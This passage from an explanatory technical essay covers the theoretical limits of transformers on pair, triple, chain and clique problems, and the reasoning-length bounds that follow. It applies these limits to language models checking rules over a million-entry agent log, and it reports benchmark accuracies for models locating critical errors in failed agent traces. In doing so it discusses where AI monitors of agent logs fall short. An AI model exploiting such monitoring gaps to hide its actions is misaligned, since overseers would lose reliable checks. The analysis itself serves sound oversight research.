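With one token per log entry, a single attention head makes as many comparisons as two nested loops, which take 17 minutes. With a more realistic 50 tokens per entry, the head's comparisons would take 29 days at the same rate, although real hardware does many comparisons at once.

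Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied what a single layer can do with these comparisons. In their pair problem, the layer receives N whole numbers and must decide for each one whether it and some number in the list add up to a multiple of M. One small head can do this by representing each number x as a point on the unit circle, at angle 2πx/M for the key and −2πx/M for the query. The product of query i and key j is then the cosine of 2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M, which is largest exactly when xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M. If the head multiplies all products by a large constant, nearly all the weight goes to the matching number.

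For triples, the layer must decide whether two further numbers exist so that all three add up to a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer can do this only if its size grows almost in proportion to N. The proof fixes the first number and divides the rest into two halves, chosen so that a triple needs one number from each half. The output for the first number is a ratio of two sums over all tokens. Each half contributes only a few numbers per head to these sums, however long it is. But checking whether two separate lists contain a matching pair can require exchanging about N bits, so the heads together must carry about N bits.

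The triple problem is artificial, and according to the paper, such problems seem rare in practice. Ordinary transformers can easily solve variants in which the matching numbers are close together or the input contains hints. A link in a log is such a hint because it identifies the other entry.

Real models have dozens of layers, and Sanford and colleagues could only conjecture that the limit on triples holds for them. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) reports that very little has been proved about models with several layers. The main exception is *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), which covers models in which each token sees only earlier ones. The task is to follow a chain of L references, looking up at each step where to go next. A model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length,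 while one more layer makes the task exponentially easier. This task is close to the indirect version of the second rule, which requires checking whether a chain of entries leads from an email to a customer file.

Changing the attention mechanism can also help with chains. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes mechanisms that compare more than two tokens at a time. Those with a tree structure can follow chains of any fixed length in quadratic time, while earlier mechanisms that handle general triples need more. This difference resembles the one between acyclic and cyclic queries.

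A stronger result holds for cliques. Theorists can convert a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision into a constant-depth circuit, and Benjamin Rossman proved that such circuits need about n^(k/4) gates to find k-cliques. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this to show that every such transformer whose width grows only logarithmically has some fixed k for which it can't detect k-cliques in a single pass. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) proves nearly the same circuit bound, with exponent (1/4 − o(1))k, when k grows slowly with n. Unlike the bounds for general algorithms in earlier sections, these bounds need no unproved assumption. They don't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, because each step adds depth.

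### Models faster than quadratic

Some newer architectures, such as Mamba, avoid comparing all pairs and run in nearly linear time. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) study the problem of finding the most or least similar pair of documents, where each document is a row of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains. Assuming SETH, no algorithm can do this in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0, so no model that runs in that time can either. A single attention head, with some processing before and after it, can decide whether any pair's similarity is above or below a given threshold.

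SETH is false, so this argument no longer works as written. Two documents have similarity zero exactly when they share no keyword, so finding the least similar pair also solves Orthogonal Vectors. The result for the least similar pair therefore still follows from the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis for short rows, which has not been refuted but has little support left. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026), which appeared a month before SETH was refuted, has the same problem. It used SETH to show that even a very rough approximation of attention takes essentially quadratic time for certain sizes of the queries and keys.

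### Reasoning step by step

Models that write out their reasoning can get around the limits on a single pass, but they need more tokens for longer inputs. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) modelled this by cutting the text at an arbitrary point. To produce the next token, the model may carry only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of earlier tokens across the cut. Under this restriction, the number of reasoning tokens needed for a version of the triple problem grows in proportion to the input length. A method that turns the problem into a series of pair problems matches this bound. Deciding whether a chain of links connects two points needs at least as many tokens as there are links, up to a constant factor.

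GPT-5.2 behaved in roughly this way on inputs of up to 101 items. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew about linearly with input size. A limit of 200 words, or about two per item, was still enough for both triples and chains at 101 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on triples at that size. At these rates, a million entries would take between two million words and 90 million tokens. An ordinary program follows all the chains in the log in a few milliseconds, so the model would do better to write that program.

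Reasoning can't reduce the number of steps a search needs. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if every algorithm for a problem needs t(n) steps and each token takes at most about n² steps, the reasoning must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. If the n^6.75 steps of the best known method for 9-cliques were necessary, a model would need n^4.75 tokens, or about 3 · 10²⁸ for a million entries.

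### How well models find errors in long traces

Researchers have tested models on much shorter logs than this one. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) describes benchmarks in which customer-service traces have a median of 14 events and coding traces a median of 35. The longest coding trace has 250 events, so the million-entry log is 4,000 times as long.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models the record of a failed run and asked them to find the critical error, the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. Three people labelled each run, and an answer counted only if it named exactly the right step. The customer-service runs averaged 29 steps and the coding runs 120.

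| Model | Customer service, 29 steps | Coding, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.3% | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.8% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-235B with TrajDebug | 52.8% | 24.4% |

Guessing would find the right step in a coding run less than 1% of the time. Coding runs differ from the other tasks in more than length, and their human labels were also less consistent. But accuracy also fell when Qi and colleagues grouped runs by length, from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a smaller drop. On the longest quarter of traces, models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse at finding the first error and 4 to 13 points worse at judging single steps.

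Finding a critical error is harder than checking a formal rule, because it requires judging what would have happened without the error. In a sample of 50 failed runs, the runs had an average of 6.6 errors besides the critical one, and the agents later repaired 62% of these. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

There is less evidence on whether errors are harder to find when they involve distant entries. According to Qi and colleagues, 46% of the critical errors in customer service and 24% in coding contradicted something earlier in the run. Nearly all the others contradicted the task instructions. So a checker almost always has to compare a step with earlier text, which may be far away in a long run. Their method, TrajDebug, summarises old steps and keeps recent ones in more detail. When they cut off long runs instead, its accuracy in customer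 service fell from 52.8% to 20.0%. This may overstate the effect of losing distant entries, because the same model scored 42.8% with a simple prompt when runs were cut off in the same way. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that its full method of organising a trace beat a simpler version by 5.1 points on traces with more than 40 steps, but by only 1.2 points on those with at most 15.

Even a rule about single entries becomes harder to apply if a model reads the whole log at once. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had seven open-weight models repeat a simple operation, such as a calculation or a table lookup, throughout a long text. Performance fell by 62.8% as the text grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

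For the rule about harmful emails, giving the model one email at a time is therefore probably better. If an email's meaning depends on its sources, a program can follow the email's links to those entries and add them to the prompt. The log has one link per entry on average. If the emails are typical and their sources are about as long as they are, this raises the cost of checking all 100,000 from $30 to about $50.
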